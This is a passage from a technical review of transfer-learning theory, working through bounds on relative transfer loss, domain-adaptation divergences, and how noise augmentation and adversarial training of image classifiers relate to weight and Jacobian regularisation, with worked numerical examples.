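In both cases, lowering c never raises the difference, as Proposition 2.1 states, but it can raise the target loss. When the target answer is 6, each reduction in c raises the target loss, which goes from 2 to 6 while the difference stays at 2. When the target answer is 1, the target loss falls until c = 1 and then rises, and the difference stays at −3 throughout the rise.

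Lowering the cap from c to c′ moves the output a distance of c − c′ directly away from the source answer, so the source loss rises by exactly c − c′. By the triangle inequality, the output's distance from the target answer rises by at most c − c′, so the target loss rises no more than the source loss.

This argument uses no information about the target, so it holds even when the target is unrelated to the source. No cap gives a better relative score than c = 0, even though the model then outputs zero for every input.

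### The pseudometric and Theorem 2.5

The general theory brings retraining back. A model g∘f consists of a feature extractor f followed by a head g, and L_S and L_T are its average losses on the source and target. Training on the source produces an extractor f and a source head g_S. The relative transfer loss is

τ = min over g of L_T(g∘f) − L_S(g_S∘f)

The transfer loss τ is the target loss with the best new head minus the source loss of the original model. A negative τ means the model does better on the target than on the source.

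The theory also needs a distance between the two domains. Let G be the set of allowed heads and F the set of extractors from which the training algorithm chooses. The (G, F)-pseudometric is

d_F(S, T) = max over f in F of | min over g of L_S(g∘f) − min over g of L_T(g∘f) |

For each extractor, fit the best head on the source and the best head on the target, and note the gap between the two losses. The distance is the largest gap over all the extractors. It is a pseudometric and not a metric because two different domains can be at distance zero. (Strictly, the definitions use the infimum and supremum, which exist even where no best head or largest gap does.)

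Theorem 2.5 states that τ ≤ d_F(S, T), and its proof is one chain of inequalities:

τ ≤ min over g of L_T(g∘f) − min over g of L_S(g∘f) ≤ | the same difference | ≤ d_F(S, T)

The first step holds because the trained source head's loss is at least the best source head's loss, so subtracting the best head's loss instead can only increase the result. The second step holds because a number is never greater than its absolute value. The last step holds because the trained extractor belongs to F, so its gap is at most the largest gap in F.

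Regularisation matters because it can restrict the algorithm to a subset of the extractors in F, and the maximum gap, d_F, cannot increase when F shrinks. Adding the source loss to both sides bounds the target loss itself, which is at most the source loss plus d_F. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off, since a smaller F can lower d_F but may leave no extractor that fits the source well.

A made-up example with two extractors shows how loosely the bound is connected to the loss. With the best heads for each, extractor A has a loss of 0.2 on the source and 0.3 on the target, while extractor B has 0.5 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.4, so d_F = 0.4. Training picks A because its source loss is lower, so τ = 0.1.

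- If regularisation removes B, d_F falls to 0.1, but training still picks A and nothing about the model changes.
- If regularisation removes A, d_F stays at 0.4. Training now has to pick B, so τ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the target loss from 0.3 to 0.9.

Both outcomes are consistent with Theorem 2.5. Shrinking the class can lower the bound without improving transfer, and it can also make transfer much worse without raising the bound.

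Xu and colleagues relate d_F to two standard distances. Suppose that, for every allowed head and extractor, the losses on any two labelled examples differ by at most L times the distance between them. Then d_F is at most L·W(S, T), where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the source examples must move to become the target examples. This suggests a reason to penalise the Jacobian, because functions that change slowly have a small L. But L has to cover every head in G, so if G contains linear heads with arbitrarily large weights, no finite L exists and the inequality does not bound d_F.

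For classification scored by the share of mistakes, d_F is also at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any event. That distance does not depend on F, so it does not show the effect of regularisation. If the two domains share no images, the distance is 1, and the bound is uninformative because the share of mistakes can never exceed 1.

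### Finite samples

Theorem 2.5 assumes perfect knowledge of both domains. Theorem 2.9 replaces them with n examples from each, and it uses Rademacher complexity to measure how easily a class of models fits noise. Give each example a random sign by flipping a coin. Then search the class for the model whose losses best match the signs, high on the pluses and low on the minuses:

Rad = (1/n) · E[ max over models of Σ ξᵢ · lossᵢ ]

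Here ξᵢ is the sign of example i, and E averages over the coin flips. A class with a single model scores zero on average, and a larger class scores at least as high as any smaller class inside it. If losses lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − p,

τ ≤ d_F(source sample, target sample) + 2 Rad_T + 4 Rad_S + 9b√(ln(8/p) / 2n)

where τ now uses the loss on the source training examples. The proof treats a sample as one more domain and uses the Rademacher complexity to limit its distance from the distribution it came from. The triangle inequality then connects the true source to the true target by way of the two samples. A smaller F lowers d_F and both Rademacher terms, so the bound still falls with regularisation.

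The last term is small when the samples are large. With b = 1 and p = 0.05, it is 0.064 for 50,000 examples from each domain and 0.45 for 1,000.

The Rademacher terms are a much bigger problem for deep networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard networks reach zero training error even on random labels. A network that can fit any labels can be wrong on the examples with a plus sign and right on those with a minus sign. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, each Rademacher complexity is then ½. The two terms add up to 3, while τ cannot exceed 1, so the theorem holds but gives no information.

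Regularisation could make the bound useful only by making the class much smaller, and the usual kinds may not do that. The 2016 study found that explicit regularisation such as weight decay was neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes this as a sign that the usual regularisers are not "regularizing enough".

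Theorem 2.9 also assumes the best head for the whole target distribution, even though its distance term uses a target sample. In practice the head has to be learned from the available target examples, and the bound leaves out the extra loss from having very few. The robust networks of Utrera and colleagues had their largest lead with only a few hundred target images.

### The target that makes the bound exact

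The upper bound is tight by Theorem 2.6, which states that for any source domain and any distribution of target inputs, there is a target for which τ = d_F. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest source loss that F and G allow, that G includes a head whose output is always zero, and that the loss meets some mild conditions. If training misses the lowest source loss by some amount, τ and d_F differ by at most that amount.

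The proof, in the appendix to Xu and colleagues' paper, constructs the target by giving each input a random label, independent of the input. The possible labels all lie at the same distance r from zero, with probabilities that make zero the best prediction. With single-number outputs and squared loss, the label is +r or −r with equal probability.

No feature helps to predict a coin flip, so the best head on the target is the zero head for every extractor, with a loss of r². The proof uses an r large enough that r² is at least the source loss from always predicting zero. Each extractor's gap is then r² minus its best source loss. Training finds the extractor with the lowest source loss, which also has the largest gap, so τ and d_F are equal.

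Suppose r = 1, always answering zero also has a loss of 1 on the source, and unregularised training reaches a source loss of 0.1. Then τ and d_F are both 0.9. If stronger regularisation raises the best source loss to 0.3, both fall to 0.7, while the target loss stays at 1. The bound is exact here and falls with regularisation, but only because the source model gets worse. The theorem does not show that the bound is close to the true value for any target on which features are useful.

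### Earlier bounds for unchanged models

Theories of domain adaptation had already bounded target loss by source loss plus a distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier with two possible labels that goes from source to target without retraining. Leaving out a term for sample size, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

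H is the set of classifiers under consideration. The divergence d_HΔH is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. It does not depend on the labels, but λ does, because λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

Xu and colleagues' distance, d_F, accounts for inputs and labels together, and it fits a separate head on each domain. This matters when the target is a new task. Suppose the inputs are identical but every label is reversed. The divergence is then zero and λ is 1, because any classifier that is right about an input on one domain is wrong about it on the other. With linear heads and a loss that treats the two labels alike, d_F is zero, because a new head can reverse its output. d_F therefore better describes transfer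 by retraining the last layer.

The older divergence is easier to estimate than d_F because it needs only unlabelled inputs, and a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs approximates it. Computing d_F requires labelled target data and a search over every extractor in F, which is infeasible for a deep network.

The older bound also implies a trade-off for regularisation. Shrinking H can only lower the divergence, but it can only raise λ, because fewer classifiers are available to do well on both domains. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) argues more generally that a useful bound needs a term for the inputs and a term for the labelling, and that reducing the divergence is not enough when no classifier suits both domains. In Theorem 2.5, the corresponding drawback of regularisation is a higher source loss, which τ subtracts.

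The older approach can also favour robustness. *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer* (2023), which uses the same kind of divergence, concludes that if the attack budget is large enough, a low adversarial loss on the source almost guarantees a low ordinary loss on the target.

### Rescaled features and the size of the class

Regularisers such as weight decay and the Jacobian penalty push training towards extractors with smaller or flatter outputs. The theory helps to explain their effect only if this lowers d_F, and with unrestricted linear heads it may not. If the features are divided by ten, a head with weights ten times larger gives the same predictions. The best head for the smaller features therefore has the same loss as before on both domains, so the gap between them is unchanged.

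Capping the norm of the features at any positive value removes extractors from F without changing d_F, because any extractor that exceeds the cap has a scaled-down copy that fits within it and has the same gap. The same argument applies to a cap on the extractor's Jacobian, because scaling the features scales their Jacobian by the same factor.

Limiting the size of the heads would close this loophole, and real heads are limited because retraining time is finite and training often includes weight decay. But the effect of regularising the extractor then depends on the retraining recipe, which the theorem leaves out. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues made the last layer larger during source training so that the features would become smaller, and relative transfer improved. Theorem 2.5 with unrestricted heads does not predict that a change of scale would improve relative transfer.

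Another difficulty is that any such cap leaves in F the extractor that outputs zero for every input. Its gap is the difference between the losses from uninformed guessing on the two domains, and d_F is always at least that large. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. With equally common classes, uninformed guessing has a loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 on ImageNet and ln 10 ≈ 2.3 on CIFAR-10. If the head for each dataset has one output per class, d_F is at least 4.6 however strong the regularisation. The bound on the CIFAR-10 loss is then at least 4.6, twice the loss from uninformed guessing.

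One could define F more narrowly, as only the extractors that training produces. That would exclude the zero extractor, but it would also remove the reason to expect F to shrink as regularisation gets stronger. When F contains every extractor under a cap, the set under a tight cap lies inside the set under a loose one. But the extractors that training produces under strong regularisation need not be among those it produces under weak regularisation, so the bound need not fall.

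Weight decay also has a scaling problem inside the extractor. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard mean and spread, so multiplying that layer's weights by ten doesn't change what it computes. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that an L2 penalty on such a network changes the effective learning rate, which is how much each training step changes the function the network computes, but has no regularising effect of its own.

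*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) tested this on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the growing weights cut the effective learning rate tenfold in the first 50 passes through the data. Preventing this decline accounted for nearly all of weight decay's benefit to generalisation. A higher effective learning rate makes training noisier, and the noise can act as a regulariser. Weight decay may therefore still lead to features that transfer better, but not by ruling out large functions, as a norm limit would in the theorem.

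### Which features remain

A single scale from weak to strong regularisation may not predict how models behave. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that things were "much more complex" in a related problem, making adversarial examples on one network that also fool another. Networks adversarially trained with small budgets were better for this and those trained with large budgets were worse, although robust networks transfer better to new tasks.

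The theorem depends on which extractors F contains, but the argument from regularisation uses only the fact that regularisation leaves fewer of them. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) exactly solve a simple model in which narrow features cause poor transfer. Their network is linear, with several layers that each multiply their input by a matrix. The correct source answer depends on one direction in the input, and the correct target answer depends on another at an angle θ to the first.

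After training from very small initial weights on unlimited source data, the extractor keeps only the source direction and discards all the others. It is perfect for the source, but a new head can only rescale the one feature it receives. With n target examples and label noise of standard deviation σ, the average squared error on the target is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

The sin²θ term does not shrink with more target data. It is 0.25 at an angle of 30° and 0.75 at 60°, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. An extractor that kept every direction could do just as well on the source, and a new head trained on enough target data could bring its target error to zero.

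Whether pretraining helps therefore depends on the angle. In a high-dimensional problem with σ = 0.2 and half as many target examples as input dimensions, training from scratch has an error of 0.54. Transfer has a lower error than this at 30° and a higher error at 60°.

Tahir and colleagues also show that distance between domains can be a poor guide to transfer. Suppose the target answers are the source answers multiplied by −10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is then large, and a larger multiplier can make it arbitrarily large. Yet a new head only has to multiply by −10. The pseudometric d_F allows for the new head, but it can still be large. Suppose an extractor that captures nothing useful has a squared loss of 1 on the source. Its loss on the target is then 100. If F contains that extractor, d_F is at least 99, while τ for a perfect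 source extractor is zero.

Regularising the new head does not help in this model. An L2 penalty of strength 1 raises the target error at 30° from 0.25 to 0.44 in the limit of many examples, and larger penalties raise it further. This does not contradict the theory of Xu and colleagues, which concerns regularising the extractor during source training. Tahir and colleagues also recommend regularising pretraining, but for nearly the opposite reason, to stop the features from collapsing onto the source task. In their simulations with nonlinear networks, pretraining that changed the features to an intermediate degree removed the cases in which transfer did worse than training from scratch.

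## Theory: when data augmentation and adversarial training act as regularisers

The bound on transfer loss falls when training chooses from a smaller set of feature extractors. This can explain why adversarially trained networks transfer well only if adversarial training shrinks that set, as a penalty on large weights might. In a linear model with squared loss, training with random noise or worst-case attacks adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. In deep networks, the similarity to a weight penalty depends on conditions that real attack budgets can break.

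### Noise and attacks on a linear model

A linear model predicts θ·x, the sum of the inputs x weighted by θ. Its residual is r = y − θ·x, where y is the correct answer, and its squared loss is r². Changing the input by δ changes the residual to r − θ·δ.

Suppose δ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each input. The average loss is then

E[(r − θ·δ)²] = r² − 2r·E[θ·δ] + E[(θ·δ)²] = r² + σ²‖θ‖²

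The middle term vanishes because the noise raises the prediction as often as it lowers it. What remains is weight decay of strength σ².

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε instead moves the input along θ, in whichever direction makes the error bigger. This shifts the prediction by ε‖θ‖, and the loss becomes

(|r| + ε‖θ‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²

If θ = (3, 4), r = 1 and σ = ε = 0.1, then ‖θ‖ = 5 and noise adds 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 to the loss. The attack raises the loss from 1 to 1.5² = 2.25, an increase of 1.25. This increase is the sum of the 0.25 that noise also adds and 2ε|r|‖θ‖ = 1, which depends on the model's error. If the model fitted the example exactly, noise and the attack would each add 0.25.

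Setting σ equal to ε favours the noise in this comparison, because noise of that size is longer than the attack when the input has many dimensions. If the two have the same typical length in d dimensions, then σ² = ε²/d and the noise adds a penalty of only ε²‖θ‖²/d. Because d is large for an ImageNet network, this penalty is close to zero, which fits how little the noise constrained training in Utrera and colleagues' experiment.

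The same calculation works for other norms. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the loss under attack as (|r| + ε‖θ‖\*)², where ‖θ‖\* is the dual norm, the largest change in the prediction that an input change of size 1 can cause. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. In the example, an ℓ∞ attacker moves both inputs by 0.1, which shifts the prediction by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 and gives a loss of 2.89. An ℓ1 attacker puts the whole change into the input with the larger weight, which shifts the prediction by 0.4 and gives a loss of 1.96.

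### One budget for the dataset or one per example

These identities come from robust regression, which fits a model to data that may contain errors. El Ghaoui and Lebret studied the least-squares case in 1997, and Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out when the equivalence with a penalty is exact. Their attacker changes the whole table of inputs X, with one row per example, by a matrix Δ under a single budget λ. If the loss is the length of the list of residuals, and the size of Δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then

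max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ λ of ‖y − (X + Δ)θ‖₂ = ‖y − Xθ‖₂ + λ‖θ‖₂

The two sides agree for every θ, so robust training and penalised training have the same solution.

Adversarial training gives each example its own budget, so the robust loss generally no longer equals the penalised loss. Suppose two examples have residuals of 1 and 0, and an attacker can shift each prediction by 0.5. The residuals become 1.5 and 0.5, a vector of length 1.58. The penalised loss is the original length, 1, plus the length of the two shifts, 0.71, which gives 1.71. The two losses are equal only when all the residuals are the same size. Bertsimas and Copenhaver prove that when the equality fails, the robust problem and the penalised problem may share no solution at any penalty strength.

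Squared loss has a similar difficulty. The term 2ε|r|‖θ‖ is not a fixed multiple of ‖θ‖, because the average of |r| changes with the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues show that this average stays constant when the correct answers are all positive, the inputs average to zero, and the weights are so small that no prediction exceeds its correct answer. Adversarial training then has the same solution as ridge regression, which penalises ‖θ‖², for ℓ2 attacks, and the same solution as the Lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm, for ℓ∞ attacks. On data from 442 diabetes patients, the solutions from ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso were almost indistinguishable across a range of strengths.

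The correspondence changes when a model has more parameters than training examples, as deep networks usually do. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm at every budget up to a threshold. Above that threshold, the solution can change abruptly.

Even in a linear model, a larger attack budget does not always mean stronger regularisation. Suppose the model is trained on a single example whose input has length 1 and whose correct answer is 1, and its weights are α times the input. With an attack budget of ε, the loss under attack is (|1 − α| + ε|α|)². The best α is 1, an exact fit, for any ε below 1, and 0 for any ε above 1. In ridge regression, by contrast, the best α is 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as the penalty λ grows.

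The strength of the matching penalty can also change during training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed linear models trained on a stream of Gaussian data, one example at a time. Under ℓ2 attacks, the loss evolves like that of ordinary least squares with a changing learning rate and ℓ2 penalty, up to constant factors that don't depend on the number of inputs. Both changes are determined by the ratio of the weights' length to the model's error. If that ratio settles, the final weights are a ridge solution, which a fixed weight decay could also reach by a different path.

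### Augmentation in a network

Data augmentation trains on altered copies of each example. Xu and colleagues consider copies of the form Wx + b, where W is a random matrix and b a random vector. They use squared loss and a linear head with a single output, and they give four conditions under which augmenting the inputs acts as a regulariser:

- W averages to the identity matrix, which leaves an input unchanged.
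- b averages to zero.
- W and b are independent.
- The changes are small enough that terms of third order and above are negligible.

To see where the conditions come from, write δ for the total change Wx + b − x, J for the model's Jacobian at x, and H for its matrix of second derivatives. To second order, the average loss over the copies is

r² − 2r·E[J·δ] + E[(J·δ)²] − r·E[δᵀHδ]

The conditions on the averages remove the second term. Because W and b are independent, the third term splits into a part from W and a part from b. For Gaussian noise, W is always the identity and the third term is σ²‖J‖², the Jacobian penalty that Hoffman and colleagues add explicitly.

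The last term, from the curvature H, can reduce the loss, because its sign depends on whether the model's prediction is too high or too low. It is therefore not a penalty in the usual sense. The term is negligible when the network is close to linear in the directions of the noise or when its prediction is already nearly correct, according to *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from brain recordings. The Jacobian approximation therefore improves late in training, as predictions become more accurate.

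Xu and colleagues tested rotation by a fixed angle and translation by a fixed distance, each applied with a fixed probability. These changes have a non-zero average, so the term −2r·E[J·δ] remains in the expected loss. For a model with one input and a residual of 1, shifting the input by 0.2 half the time lowers the average loss by 0.18 if the weight is 1 and raises it by 0.22 if the weight is −1. Weight decay would penalise both weights equally. Shifting by +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability does act as a penalty, adding 0.04 to the average loss for either weight.

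This repair does not work for photographs. Xu and colleagues say that translation breaks the condition on b, but moving a picture sideways rearranges its pixel values, which is the work of a matrix W, not an added vector b. Averaging left and right shifts blurs the picture, so W does not average to the identity. Moving a sharp photograph by a few pixels also changes many values by large amounts, which breaks the condition that changes be small.

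The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an augmentation that fails them may still help transfer. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, noise improved relative transfer, while rotation and translation barely affected it.

Impulse noise replaces random pixels with extreme values, so the average change also need not be zero. The expansion in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) contains the loss on the clean image, a term involving the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a curvature term. The gradient term becomes a penalty on the size of the gradient only when it is replaced by an upper bound, and training that lowers the term need not lower the bound.

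When the augmentation acts on the features f(x) instead of the input, replacing them with Wf(x) + b, the calculation is exact even for large changes because the head is linear. A random b penalises only the head, which fixed-feature transfer discards, so regularising the extractor requires a random W. If W multiplies each feature by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance s², the penalty is s² times the sum of (feature × head weight)², and the extractor can reduce it by making its features smaller.

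In networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive signals and replace negative ones with zero, it matters whether training averages the predictions for noisy copies of an input or averages their losses. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative H is zero except at the kinks between pieces. Suppose the correct answer exceeds the prediction by 1, and noise raises the prediction by 0.5 in one copy and lowers it by 0.5 in another. Averaging the two predictions first gives the original prediction, so the squared-error loss stays at 1. Averaging the two losses gives (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. Training on the average prediction therefore adds no penalty to second order in the noise, while training on the average loss, the ordinary way to use augmented images, keeps the Jacobian penalty.

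### Adversarial training inside one linear region

The same linear pieces allow an exact result about attacks on deep networks. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, study a version of adversarial training that keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds λ times the largest change in the logits that an attacker can cause. The logits are the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. If every input within the budget lies in the same linear piece as x, the change in the logits is exactly Jδ, and

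max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ = ε · max over ‖v‖ ≤ 1 of ‖Jv‖

The maximum on the right is the operator norm of J. When inputs and outputs are both measured in the ℓ2 norm, it is the largest singular value of J, the most that J can stretch a vector of length 1. PGD finds it by multiplying repeatedly by J and its transpose, much like the power method, a standard algorithm for this. Roth and colleagues prove that the two procedures become the same in the limit of very large PGD steps.

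Noise and attacks therefore penalise different properties of the Jacobian. Suppose one Jacobian stretches two perpendicular directions by 3 and 4, and another stretches them by 5 and 0. The sum of squared entries is 25 for both, so Gaussian noise penalises them equally. The attack penalty is proportional to the largest stretch, which is 4 for the first and 5 for the second.

Ordinary adversarial training differs from this version because its attacker maximises the loss, not the change in the logits. A perturbation that raises every class's logit by the same amount can change the logits a lot without changing the probabilities or the loss. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) also penalises changes in the output, so its objective matches adversarial training only to the extent that the directions that raise the loss are also the ones the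 network amplifies.

Results from one-step training are another reason for caution about the operator norm as an explanation of transfer. Roth and colleagues argue that a single attack step does not generally approximate the largest singular value well enough to protect against attacks with many steps. Yet in Utrera and colleagues' study, one-step training worked nearly as well for transfer as multi-step training. Either a rough version of the penalty is enough for transfer, or the gain comes from something else.

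### Budgets that cross linear regions

How large a budget fits inside one region depends on the network. Xu and colleagues work out a simple case with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are the identity matrix and there are no offsets. The distance from an input to the nearest kink is then its smallest absolute pixel value. A photograph with one perfectly black pixel, stored as zero, lies on a kink, so no positive budget meets the condition. Adding layers adds kinks, so the distance can only shrink or stay the same. (The paper's appendix describes it as nondecreasing in the number of layers, which appears to be a slip.)

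Roth and colleagues tested larger budgets on CIFAR-10. They trained some networks adversarially and others with the operator-norm penalty, tuned so that clean accuracy matched. The attack budget was the smallest at which almost every attacked image fooled an ordinary network. Both kinds of network were equally robust, and both stayed close to linear for perturbations up to that budget, much more so than ordinary networks. The approximation therefore held well beyond a single region, at least on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason is that training flattens the network around the data, so the match should be better at the end of training than at the start.

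The flattening was also local, as both methods enlarged the linear regions around test images but had no effect around inputs of random pixel values. A penalty applied to source images may therefore do little to the network's behaviour on target images that lie far from them. But random pixels are much further from photographs than any target dataset is, so this test does not show how far the effect reaches.

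Recent work on distributionally robust optimisation gives a more general approximation that does not need linear regions. An attacker may replace the training data with any distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ε. According to *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025), the worst-case loss equals the average loss, plus ε times a measure of the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than ε. If ε limits how far each example can move, rather than the average distance moved, the problem is adversarial training and the measure is the average dual norm of the gradient.

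In the linear example, the gradient term is 1.0 and the remainder is 0.25 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01 they are 0.1 and 0.0025, so the remainder falls from a quarter of the gradient term to a fortieth.

Other results of 2025 also limit the equivalence:

- *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) relies on a version in which the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. Adversarial training normally keeps its budget fixed however much data there is.
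- *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) cautions that the exact penalty form does not generally hold, especially for models without a fixed parametric form.
- *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) presents the penalty as an upper bound based on the steepest slope of the loss. Some loss with that slope reaches the bound, but a particular loss may not.

### Theorem C.4 and the set of extractors

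Matching an attack to a penalty does not yet show that fewer extractors remain. Xu and colleagues address this step in their Theorem C.4, which starts from the objective

Obj_λ = average squared error + λε · average ‖J(x)‖₂

Here J is the Jacobian of the whole model, ‖J‖₂ is its largest singular value, and the averages are over the training examples. The set F_λ contains every extractor that, with some allowed head, scores at least as well on this objective as a model that always outputs zero. An allowed head is linear, and its weight vector for each feature has at least some minimum length. The theorem is that if λ₁ < λ₂, then F_λ₂ is strictly smaller than F_λ₁, which is strictly smaller than the set of all extractors.

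The zero model's Jacobian is zero, so its score is the same for every λ. Raising λ never improves any other model's score, so every extractor that qualifies at λ₂ also qualifies at the smaller λ₁, and the first set lies inside the second. For example, suppose the zero model has a loss of 10, and an extractor with its only allowed head has a squared error of 4 and a Jacobian norm of 12. At λε = 0.5 the extractor's score is 4 + 6 = 10, so it just qualifies. At λε = 0.6 its score is 11.2, so it no longer qualifies.

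F_λ is much larger than the set of extractors that training would plausibly produce, because a trained network does far better than one that always outputs zero. A stronger penalty may therefore remove only extractors that training would never have produced.

The "strictly smaller" part of the theorem has even less bearing on transfer. To prove strictness, Xu and colleagues construct extractors with features so large that even the smallest allowed source head makes the outputs too big. The target head has no minimum size, so it can undo the scaling, and removing these extractors need not change target performance. Xu and colleagues also claim in the theorem that the set of possible target models shrinks strictly, but their proof in the appendix covers only the extractors.

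The theorem varies λ and keeps ε small enough for the linear-region identity to hold. Salman and colleagues varied ε, so the theorem applies to their networks only if the approximation holds at every ε they used on ImageNet. The theorem also assumes squared loss, whereas image classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy.

There is no corresponding theorem for data augmentation. Xu and colleagues derive the extra terms in the loss, then write that the resulting set of extractors is "reasonably expected" to be a subset of the original one. For Gaussian noise on a ReLU network, the short half of the proof above would also work for the approximate loss, because σ²‖J‖² is never negative and is zero for the zero model. For networks with smooth activations, the curvature term can be negative, so stronger noise could allow an extractor that weaker noise excludes.

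## Theory: when robustness does limit the loss under a shift

One line of theory shows that robustness limits the loss under shifts that move each input by a small amount and leave its label unchanged. On such a shift, a model's average loss cannot exceed its adversarial loss, however the model was trained. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, robustness has no independent role.

### The worst nearby distribution

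The argument starts from a second reading of the adversarial loss. Let P be the source distribution. Someone shifts it by moving each example by at most ε, in any direction, without changing its label, and the result is a new distribution Q. Then

average over P of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ] = max over Q of [ average over Q of L(x, y) ]

For any Q, each moved example has a loss no higher than the worst loss within ε of its starting point, so the average over Q cannot exceed the left side. Moving every example to its worst point gives a permitted Q whose average loss equals the left side. Suppose two images have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, which rise to 0.5 and 0.9 at their worst points. The adversarial loss is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.7, and moving the two images within the budget cannot give a higher average.

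*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. A loss that counts mistakes takes only two values, so the result applies to accuracy. A classifier with 50% robust accuracy at budget ε is therefore at least 50% accurate on every permitted Q. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives another version, in which the permitted distributions form a ball of radius ε in the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

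That 50% is a floor on the robust model's accuracy, and it does not show that the model beats an ordinary one. An ordinary network with no robust accuracy can still score 90% on a particular Q, because natural shifts are not chosen to make the network fail on each image. Published robust accuracies are also upper estimates, so the true floor may be lower. A guarantee requires a proof, for each image counted, that no permitted change flips the prediction.

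The limit must apply to each example's movement. If it applied only to the average distance, a shift could leave 99 of 100 images unchanged and move the other by 100ε. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* shows that the worst loss under an average limit is at least as high as the adversarial loss, so adversarial robustness is the weaker requirement.

The equality is consistent with the toy example in which robustness is unrelated to transfer, because in that example the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. The equality applies to a shift in which the inputs move and each keeps its correct answer.

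### How far the guarantee reaches

The usual attack budgets are small compared with natural shifts. Raising all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, brightens it visibly but harmlessly. This change has an ℓ2 length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, about 22 times the budget of 0.25 that Xu and colleagues used to test robustness. Pairing the original images with the brightened ones differently would not bring the average distance below 5.5, because the average image has itself moved that far.

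The table gives the largest uniform change in brightness that fits within some common budgets, in steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. A change of 0.1 is 25.5 steps.

| Image size | Budget | Largest uniform change (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 0.25 in ℓ2 | 1.2 |
| 32×32 | 0.5 in ℓ2 | 2.3 |
| 32×32 | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 8 |
| 224×224 | 3 in ℓ2 | 2.0 |
| 224×224 | 4/255 in ℓ∞ | 4 |

The guarantee therefore covers faint sensor noise, light recompression and slight differences in exposure. It does not cover visible fog, strong blur, a different camera angle or a new background. It also does not cover new tasks, because their labels change.

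The guarantee also doesn't cover shifts that break a correlation, even when every test image resembles some training image. In Waterbirds, the share of birds on the matching background falls from 95% in training to 50% in the test set. Turning the training distribution into the test distribution requires changing the background behind 45% of the birds, so the distance between the two is as large as the difference between a lake background and a forest background.

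Outside the budget the theory gives no information, and a robust model may do well or badly there.

### A theorem for trained networks

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, use the equality to bound the loss on shifted data by quantities from the training set. Let ρ be the average, over the training examples, of the largest change in loss that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2r can cause. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − θ, the worst loss over all shifts of size up to r differs from the training loss by at most

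ρ + M · √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · ln 2 + 2 ln(1/θ) ] / n )

Here M is the largest possible loss, d the number of input values, D the largest ℓ1 distance between two inputs and n the number of training examples. The proof divides the input space into cells at most r wide. A new image lies within r of any training image in its cell, and the shift moves it by up to r more, so the model has to be robust at 2r. The square root accounts for cells that contain more or fewer training images than expected.

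The number of cells makes the bound useless for images. Yi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, so r is 1/255. Even on the generous assumption that no two images differ by more than 0.1 per value on average, D is about 300 and the exponent is about 39 million. 6,144 raised to that power is vastly larger than the 50,000 training images. The bound does not grow with the size of the network, which Yi and colleagues count as an advantage, but it grows enormously with the size of the input.

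Fresh test images avoid this problem. If someone could compute the exact worst-case loss on 10,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the true adversarial loss at 0.012M above the measured average, with 95% confidence. The equality means the same bound would hold for every shift within the budget.

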